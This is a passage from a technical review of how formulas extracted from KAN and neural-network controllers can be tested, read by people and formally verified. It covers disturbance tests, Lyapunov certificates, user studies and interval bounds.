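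Disturbance tests can use established methods for testing network policies. In three separate tests, *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds normally distributed noise to the observations, adds noise to the actions and clips the result, and multiplies the robot's body mass by a factor. *Learning When to Act* (2026) tests pendulum and cart-pole policies with masses 30% above and below the nominal value, and under constant, periodic and sudden disturbances. A classical controller failed on both systems at 70% of the nominal mass because the lighter system moved faster than the controller's model predicted. The learned policies stayed stable, and every episode under disturbances ended safely. But a safety filter intervened more often as the disturbances grew, so a test of an extracted formula should also report results with the filter off.

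Algebra can replace part of the mass test for a short formula. Near upright, the CMA-ES formula produces the angular acceleration

$$\theta'' \approx \left(\frac{15}{l} - \frac{24.5}{l^2 m}\right)\theta - \frac{6.3}{l^2 m}\,\omega$$

The rod returns to upright only if the bracket is negative, which requires $l\,m < 1.63$. At the nominal length, the formula can therefore balance a rod up to 63% heavier than the one it was tuned on, at least for small deviations. Testing whether it can still swing the heavier rod up requires simulation.

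Tests should also cover missing sensors. In *Discovering Continuous-Time Memory-Based Symbolic Policies using Genetic Programming* (2024), evolved formulas without memory performed poorly on an oscillator and an acrobot when the velocities were hidden. Formulas with an internal state that changes over time still worked well, but finding them required a much larger search. The pendulum formulas above have no memory, so they need a measured or estimated velocity.

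It is easy to check whether a formula can divide by zero before running any simulation. In the cartpole formula, the denominator reaches zero when the pole leans by about 22 degrees and moves back towards upright at just over 2.2 radians per second. At that angle, changing the angular velocity from −2.20 to −2.25 flips the output from full force in one direction to full force in the other. A slightly noisy sensor could make the motor switch back and forth near this point, whose exact location is uncertain because the printed coefficients are rounded. One of the longer pendulum formulas also contains a fraction, with denominator $-0.014\,\omega^2 - 0.207$. For velocities from −8 to 8, interval arithmetic places this between −1.10 and −0.21, so it can't reach zero. The same check can show whether the argument of a logarithm or square root ever becomes negative, which matters because the libraries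 used for KAN conversion often include both functions.

Extrapolation tests should use states beyond the recorded range of every input, first one variable at a time and then in combination. Simulator limits can hide problems in these tests. The pendulum simulator caps the velocity at 8 radians per second, and some of the proven orbits reach this cap. A real machine has no such cap, so the formula also needs a test without it.

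The worst-case search should include disturbances as well as starting states, for instance the timing and strength of three pushes. *Learning Robust Regions of Attraction Using Rollout-Enhanced Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) computes the most damaging permitted disturbance separately for each state, to find the starting states from which a system reaches its target under any permitted disturbance. Worst-case search is most useful during development, because each failure it finds can become a new starting state for the next round of tuning.

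Random tests add an estimate of how common failures are. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) treats each combination of a start and a disturbance as a scenario and seeks statistical guarantees for neural policies over sets of scenarios. If 100 independent random episodes contain no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3% at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% at the same confidence takes about 3,000 episodes without a failure, and the result applies only to the distribution the tester sampled.

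A certificate can exclude failures altogether within a region. The usual tool is a Lyapunov function $V$, which is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and smaller after every step:

$$V\bigl(F(s,f(s))\bigr) < V(s)$$

If this holds for every state except the target in a region $V(s) \le c$, the region can't contain a periodic orbit, because $V$ would have to return to its starting value after falling at every step. *LLM2Cert* (2026) uses a language model to propose such functions, then checks them against a specific policy with an automated solver or the proof assistant Lean. In *Learning from Demonstrations Meets Symbolic Control* (2026), "symbolic control" refers to finite approximations of a control system, which help guarantee that a learned motion reaches the neighbourhood of its goal in finite time, rather than to a policy written as a formula. No Lyapunov function can cover every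 starting state for the gradient-tuned pendulum formula, because its region would have to exclude the rotations proven to exist in the training simulator.

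## What a person can learn and verify from an extracted formula

People use an extracted formula for four purposes, and a formula that is good enough for one may be useless for another.

| Purpose | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Predict an action by hand | Few operations, and inputs whose values the person knows |
| See how an input affects the action | Inputs with a physical meaning, few interactions, and no inputs that nearly duplicate each other |
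| Find a fault | A formula that either controls the system itself or matches the controller in the states where the fault appears |
| Prove a property | An exact definition over a stated region and, for any property of the motion, a model of the controlled system |

Nobody appears to have published a user study of formulas extracted from a KAN controller. The evidence on readability below comes from decision trees, linear rules and small MLPs, and the results on verifying KANs come from regression and classification.

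### Following the arithmetic

Zachary Lipton's essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018) distinguishes between simulating a model and understanding its parts. A person simulates a model by working through its whole calculation in a reasonable time. Understanding the parts requires every input, constant and step to have an intuitive meaning.

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) includes a policy that a person can both learn from and verify. The policy drives an underpowered car out of a valley. It computes three scores from the car's position $x$ and velocity $v$, then takes the action with the highest score. The last two columns give the scores near the bottom of the valley, at $x = -0.5$.

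| Action | Score | Moving right, $v = 0.02$ | Moving left, $v = -0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push left | $0.969x - 30.830v + 0.575$ | −0.53 | 0.71 |
| Coast | $-0.205x + 22.592v - 0.630$ | −0.08 | −0.98 |
| Push right | $-0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054$ | 0.60 | 0.27 |

Computing the action takes six multiplications. The large coefficients on $v$ show that the policy builds up energy by pushing in the direction of motion.

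A person can simulate the linear rule for Ms. Pac-Man in *ReShap* but can't understand its parts. A neural network first compresses the screen into 16 numbers, and for one state the rule gives

$$5.68 - 0.419\times 8.85 + 0.190\times 4.40 + 0.0651\times 8.25 + 0.272\times 12.54 \approx 6.76$$

which rounds to action 7. Anyone with a calculator can predict this action. But the 16 numbers have no names, so the prediction doesn't reveal whether the agent is chasing a pellet or fleeing from a ghost. *ReShap* makes the same point about its lunar lander, whose rules are easier to read because their inputs are quantities such as velocity, angle and leg contact.

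Predicting one action is also much easier than predicting behaviour over many steps. To find out whether the pendulum will first swing left or right, a person would have to alternate repeatedly between the formula and the equation of motion. *Temporally Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees* (Hirota, Sane and Paleja, 2026) trains decision trees that output several future actions at once. In one version, the controller executes only the action for the current step and displays the others as a forecast. In simulation, the best trees matched neural policies in three of four environments with up to 80% fewer parameters. A symbolic policy could make similar forecasts with one formula per future step, but would be several times as long.

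### The effect of a single input

An additive formula shows each input's effect separately. With products or nested functions, an input's effect can depend on the other inputs. In the pendulum formula, for example, the effect of velocity reverses between the top and the bottom of the swing.

Nesting can mislead a reader who looks at one curve at a time. Suppose a two-layer KAN computes

$$a = z^2, \qquad z = \phi_1(x) + \phi_2(y)$$

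The slope of the action with respect to $x$ is $2z\,\phi_1'(x)$. If $\phi_1$ rises steadily, the action rises with $x$ when $z$ is positive and falls when $z$ is negative. The plot of $\phi_1$ alone doesn't show whether increasing $x$ raises or lowers the action.

Correlated inputs are another problem, because a formula can be evaluated at combinations of values that the system can't produce. A real rod can't change $\cos\theta$ gradually while $\sin\theta$ stays the same, so the slope with respect to $\cos\theta$ alone has no physical meaning. It makes more sense to vary the angle, which changes both. *ReShap* warns that hiding some inputs from a policy can also create unrealistic states and make estimates of importance unreliable. It instead averages the policy's output over visited states that share the known inputs. This avoids impossible states, but it can assign importance to an input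 that the policy doesn't use if that input helps predict one that it does.

When several formulas fit about equally well, the safest conclusions are those that all of them support. Both tuned pendulum formulas from Cyranka and colleagues damp the motion at the top and add energy at the bottom, so those features are unlikely to be artifacts of the fit. The two formulas apply opposite torques to a motionless horizontal rod, so their behavior there is weak evidence about the teacher.

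### How size defeats reading

The simulated robots HalfCheetah and Walker2d each have 17 inputs and six motors. For either robot, a two-layer KAN with ten hidden nodes has $17\times 10 + 10\times 6 = 230$ edge functions before pruning. Replacing each edge function with a formula that has four constants gives a policy with 920 constants.

The written policy contains more functions than the network has curves, because the six motors share the inner functions but each motor's formula has to repeat them. Each formula contains ten outer functions, and each of those contains 17 inner ones, which makes $10\times(1+17) = 180$ functions per motor and 1,080 in total. Another hidden layer of ten nodes would raise the number of curves only from 230 to 330, but the number of functions in the written formulas would grow from 1,080 to 10,860. It is therefore better to print a deep KAN's formula in stages,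 with a name for each hidden node, although a reader then has to remember what the nodes stand for.

Pruning can make each motor's formula much shorter. If a motor depends on three hidden nodes and each node depends on two inputs, its formula has only nine functions. How far pruning can go depends on how much of the network can be removed before it stops controlling the robot.

Much larger KANs can only be inspected in a different way. *QuadKAN* (Wang and Tao, 2025) trains a simulated four-legged robot to cross ground with obstacles. The controller receives depth images and 84 numbers describing the robot's joints, posture and recent actions, and sets 12 joint targets. On the training terrain it averaged 15 collisions, compared with 63 for a similar controller built from MLPs, though both figures varied widely between runs. A camera-only KAN in the same study has 2.63 million parameters,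 and the full controller apparently has 2.22 million.

Wang and Tao examine these networks without extracting a formula. They plot the distribution of the spline weights, compare the curves with a standard fixed function, and summarise the weights' size and spread in each layer. They find larger and more varied weights in the full controller than in the camera-only one. Such statistics may help an engineer diagnose training, but they don't show what the robot does with its left front leg when it leans to the right.

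Wang and Tao's design also makes individual curves hard to interpret. Each unit in the part that processes the robot's posture applies a spline to a weighted sum of all its inputs, so the curve's horizontal axis combines joint angles, rotation speeds and earlier commands. They describe the controller's sensitivity to posture as interpretable, but engineers can calculate the same sensitivities for an MLP.

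### User studies and substitutes for them

In *ReShap*'s user study, 50 participants saw Ms. Pac-Man states with a decision tree and had to work out which action the tree would choose. The study recorded their accuracy and response time over four trials, and participants then rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) describes a similar prediction task, as well as one in which participants watch clips of the original agent and its interpretable copy and rate their trust in each.

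*ReShap* concludes that its policies preserve human comprehension and trust. The prediction task shows at most that people can follow this tree. It doesn't test whether they can predict the original agent in states where the tree differs from it. The study includes only one kind of model, so it can't show whether a tree works better than a formula. Trust ratings are even harder to interpret, because a person can trust a clear but inaccurate copy of the agent.

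Kohler and colleagues cite earlier user studies in which people found decision trees easier to understand than equation-based models, including linear ones. Those studies covered classification, not control, and engineers who work with equations every day may respond differently. The studies are still evidence against assuming that a closed-form expression is the most readable form for everyone.

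Because user studies are expensive, Kohler and colleagues looked for measures that don't need participants. They distilled trained networks into about 40,000 smaller policies of four kinds: linear rules, ordinary decision trees, trees that branch on weighted sums, and small MLPs. They then rewrote each selected policy as a plain sequence of Python operations, so that none could benefit from fast array routines. They used the time per decision as a proxy for the effort of working out one action, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

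Decision time and program size can rank policies in opposite orders. A decision tree runs only one branch per decision, so trees were faster than MLPs. But a tree's program contains every branch, and some MLP programs were shorter than those of trees with a similar number of parameters. No kind of policy had the best balance of return and simplicity on every task. An MLP did best on the lunar lander and a tree on Pong. The number of state variables was the strongest predictor of both measures, with an importance of 81% for decision time and 36% for size. In the game Seaquest, which has 180 state variables, none of the small policies reached the target score.

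These measures would be less informative for extracted formulas. The only formulas Kohler and colleagues tested were linear rules. A formula without branches uses every operation at every step, so time and size would tend to rise together. A processor computes a hyperbolic tangent almost instantly, while a person needs a calculator. Neither measure reflects whether an input is an angular velocity or an unnamed image feature. A more useful study would give engineers a tree, a short formula and a set of KAN plots for the same controller, and ask them to predict its actions and find a planted fault.

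### What the formula leaves out

A policy formula relates states to actions, so a reader can't learn from it why training produced that relation. If the pendulum formula applies a moderate torque in some state, the cause could be the reward's small penalty on torque, the smoothness of the network or training that stopped too early. Retraining without the penalty would help distinguish these causes. The formula also doesn't determine the reward, since multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged.

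The actor's formula also omits the critic's value estimates. It may output full force both when a cart is about to recover and when no force can keep it on its track. The critic might assign these states very different values, but a person with only the formula can't see that difference.

The formula also doesn't show how the original network computed its actions. In a network whose units output $\max(0,z)$, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights changes no action. Two networks can also reach the same result by different steps. One might compute $|x|$ as $\max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$ and the other as $\sqrt{x^2}$, but the formula $|x|$ describes the behaviour of both. To find out which steps a network uses, researchers have to examine or alter the activity of its hidden units.

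A formula from a KAN trained directly as the actor comes closer to describing how the network computes its actions, because each edge formula approximates a curve that the network evaluates. Simplifying the full expression can hide these edge computations. The curves may also be arbitrary, as in the earlier example of $\sin(x)/x$.

### Explaining a network or replacing it

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argued that people shouldn't rely on simplified explanations of opaque models when the stakes are high. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would make the model unnecessary. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases, and its users may not know which ones. Hirota and colleagues take the same view of explanations in control, and warn that those added after training can create a false sense of security.

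In *ReShap*, a logistic regression distilled from a lunar-lander agent chose the same action as the agent in 73% of states but earned 198% of the agent's return. An investigator who used it to explain the agent would be describing a much better controller. A decision tree agreed with the agent in 78% of states but earned only 46% of the agent's return.

The case for distillation after training is mainly practical. Some controllers are already in use, and neural networks are often easier to train than formulas. On hard tasks, a readable policy may also perform much worse than a network. Rudin's argument applies fully only if the network stays in control. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, train a neural network to drive a simulated racing car, then search for a short program that behaves like it. If the program then drives the car,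 the network was needed only to find the program. A formula can likewise replace the network it was distilled from, so that readers study the controller that is running.

How to fix a fault also depends on whether the formula or the network is in service. If the formula is deployed, editing it repairs the controller directly. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distils agents into tree-shaped programs and reports that people can explain and edit them. If the network remains in service, a suspicious term in the formula, such as the one for packet loss in the load-balancing formula, may not reflect a fault in the network. Giving the network the same states would show whether it makes the same mistake.

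### Proving something about the motion

Some properties concern only the policy, so a solver can check them without knowing how the environment behaves. For a lunar lander, Kohler and colleagues suggest checking that the policy never pushes the craft downwards near the ground. They ran 500 random queries of this kind per environment and found that, for MLPs, the time to prove that no state violated the property grew exponentially with the policy's size.

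Whether the lander crashes, or whether a pendulum reaches upright, depends on the motion as well. A Lyapunov function, introduced in the previous section, can prove that the rod settles. Near upright, the pendulum formula of Cyranka and colleagues leads to $\theta'' \approx -9.5\,\theta - 6.3\,\omega$. One suitable function is

$$V = 1.165\,\theta^2 + 0.105\,\theta\omega + 0.088\,\omega^2$$

It is positive everywhere except at $\theta = \omega = 0$, and under the approximate equation it changes at a rate of

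$$\frac{dV}{dt} \approx -\theta^2 - \omega^2$$

A proof for the full equation must also cover the error of this approximation, which we can bound with ordinary calculus because the formula is explicit. The derivative $dV/dt$ stays below $-0.8\,(\theta^2+\omega^2)$ if the rod is within 0.2 radians of upright and the torque is within the motor's limit. Both conditions hold wherever $V \le 0.04$. If a rod starts in this region, $V$ keeps falling, so the rod can't leave and must settle upright. The region includes every rod that starts at rest within 10 degrees of upright. The argument assumes that the controller updates the torque continuously, so a controller that acts every 0.05 seconds needs the step-by-step condition given earlier.

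The formula alone would not have been enough for this proof, which also uses the rod's mass, its length and the strength of gravity.

A weaker version of the proof also covers the original network if its torque can be shown to stay within 0.1 of the formula's throughout the region. $V$ then still falls except very close to upright, and the rod ends up within about 5 degrees of vertical.

### What a closed form adds

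Closed form helps most when the policy and the model are both polynomials. The pendulum formula is a polynomial in $c = \cos\theta$, $s = \sin\theta$ and $\omega$, and so are the equations of motion:

$$s' = c\,\omega, \qquad c' = -s\,\omega, \qquad \omega' = 15s + 3a$$

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) describes how sum-of-squares optimisation can find and check a Lyapunov function $V$ for polynomial systems. The solver tries to write the rate at which $V$ falls as a sum of squares, which is never negative. For example, $x^2 - 2xy + 2y^2$ equals $(x-y)^2 + y^2$. The published pendulum formula that divides by $\cos\theta$ is not a polynomial, and an MLP with hyperbolic tangents would first need a polynomial approximation with a known error.

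Reachability analysis starts with a set of states, computes a set that contains every possible next state, and repeats. If none of these sets includes an unsafe state, such as a cart beyond the end of its track, the controller is safe for that many steps. The interval proofs of bad pendulum orbits in the previous section use the same kind of calculation to establish failures. An explicit formula can keep the sets smaller because algebra can remove repeated occurrences of a variable, which interval arithmetic treats as independent.

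Stability can be proved without a formula. *Stochastic Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees for Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (2024) verifies a region of starting states from which a neural policy stabilizes a pendulum, though its solver can handle only systems with few variables. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023) learns policies and Lyapunov functions together and checks them with mixed-integer programming. For a small network, direct verification may be simpler than extracting a formula, and the result applies to the network itself.

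The critic may supply a candidate for $V$, a possibility that *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) investigates. If each step has a cost $\ell(s)$ and future costs count for less by a factor $\gamma$, the total cost $J$ of following the policy satisfies

$$J(s) = \ell(s) + \gamma J(s')$$

where $s'$ is the next state. $J$ therefore falls only if $\ell(s) > (1-\gamma)J(s)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the cost of the current step has to exceed 1% of the total. A policy can violate this condition by paying little now and a lot later, so its value function doesn't automatically prove stability.

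When engineers don't know a system's equations of motion, a KAN may help find them. Liu, Bacsa and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Kolmogorov-Arnold Neural ODEs for Interpretable Learning and Symbolic Discovery*, use measured accelerations to recover formulas for the motion of oscillators, including the cubic stiffness of one standard example. Such a model and a policy formula could together describe the whole feedback loop. A proof about the loop would still need a bound on the model's error, which a good fit to recorded motion doesn't provide.

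Shen, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov-Based Kolmogorov-Arnold Network (KAN) Adaptive Control*, prove stability with a KAN in the loop, but the proof doesn't depend on anyone reading the KAN. The network estimates unknown forces on the system while the controller runs. For one state variable, the tracking error $e$ follows

$$e' = (\text{error of the KAN} + \text{disturbance}) - k_e\,e - k_s\,\mathrm{sign}(e)$$

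The last term always pushes $e$ towards zero with strength $k_s$. If $k_s$ exceeds the largest possible value of the bracket, $e^2$ falls whatever the KAN has learned. The full proof also covers the changes in the network's weights. The same reasoning works for an unreadable network if its error bound is known.

### Verifying a KAN without converting it

A proof about an extracted formula doesn't automatically cover the KAN it came from. If the KAN is the deployed controller, it makes sense to verify its edge functions directly. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) describes the simplest method in its work on classifiers. For a given range of inputs, the method takes the lowest and highest value of every edge function and adds them up at the nodes, layer by layer, to get a range that must contain the output.

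Interval arithmetic gives the exact range of each output of a single KAN layer with independent inputs, because each input appears only once in each sum. Deeper networks get looser bounds. Suppose a KAN computes $xy$ as $\frac14[(x+y)^2-(x-y)^2]$, with $x$ between 0.9 and 1.1 and $y$ between −0.1 and 0.1. Both $x+y$ and $x-y$ then lie between 0.8 and 1.2, and their squares lie between 0.64 and 1.44, so the computed bounds on the output are −0.2 and 0.2. The true range is −0.11 to 0.11. The computed range is nearly twice as wide because interval arithmetic treats the two squares as independent, although both depend on $x$ and $y$. Applied to the formula $xy$, it gives the exact range, so in this case converting the network to a formula makes verification easier.

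Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues (2026) obtain tighter bounds on the output of KANs in *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions*. They replace each curve with a few straight segments and a bound on the error, using more segments for the curves whose errors affect the output most. A mixed-integer solver then finds the range of the output. With an average of five segments per curve, the method gave the tightest bounds on 10 of 13 networks, which had from 20 to about 22,000 parameters. For the largest of these, a weather model, the width of the output range was 0.511, compared with 0.715 using simple intervals. Under nearly all their settings, a network with 53,200 parameters was too large to solve within the time limit of 1,000 seconds per problem.

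The bounds are fairly loose. Making the input range ten times as wide often widened the output range by only a few per cent, which suggests that much of the output width came from the straight-line approximation. The implementation also samples each curve at 1,000 points and omits the correction for error between them, because that error was judged negligible in the cases checked. A strict safety proof would have to include that correction. These tests bound a network's output for one set of inputs, so a proof about a controller would have to repeat the calculation together with a model of the system.

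A KAN can represent the certificate instead of the policy. *Automatic Grid Updates for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks using Layer Histograms* (2025) trains a KAN variant as a control Lyapunov function, a function $V$ that some available action can always reduce. Eduardo Sontag's formula then computes a stabilising action from the slopes of $V$ and the equations of motion. This removes the need to extract a policy, but the learned $V$ must satisfy the Lyapunov conditions throughout the region, including between the training states.
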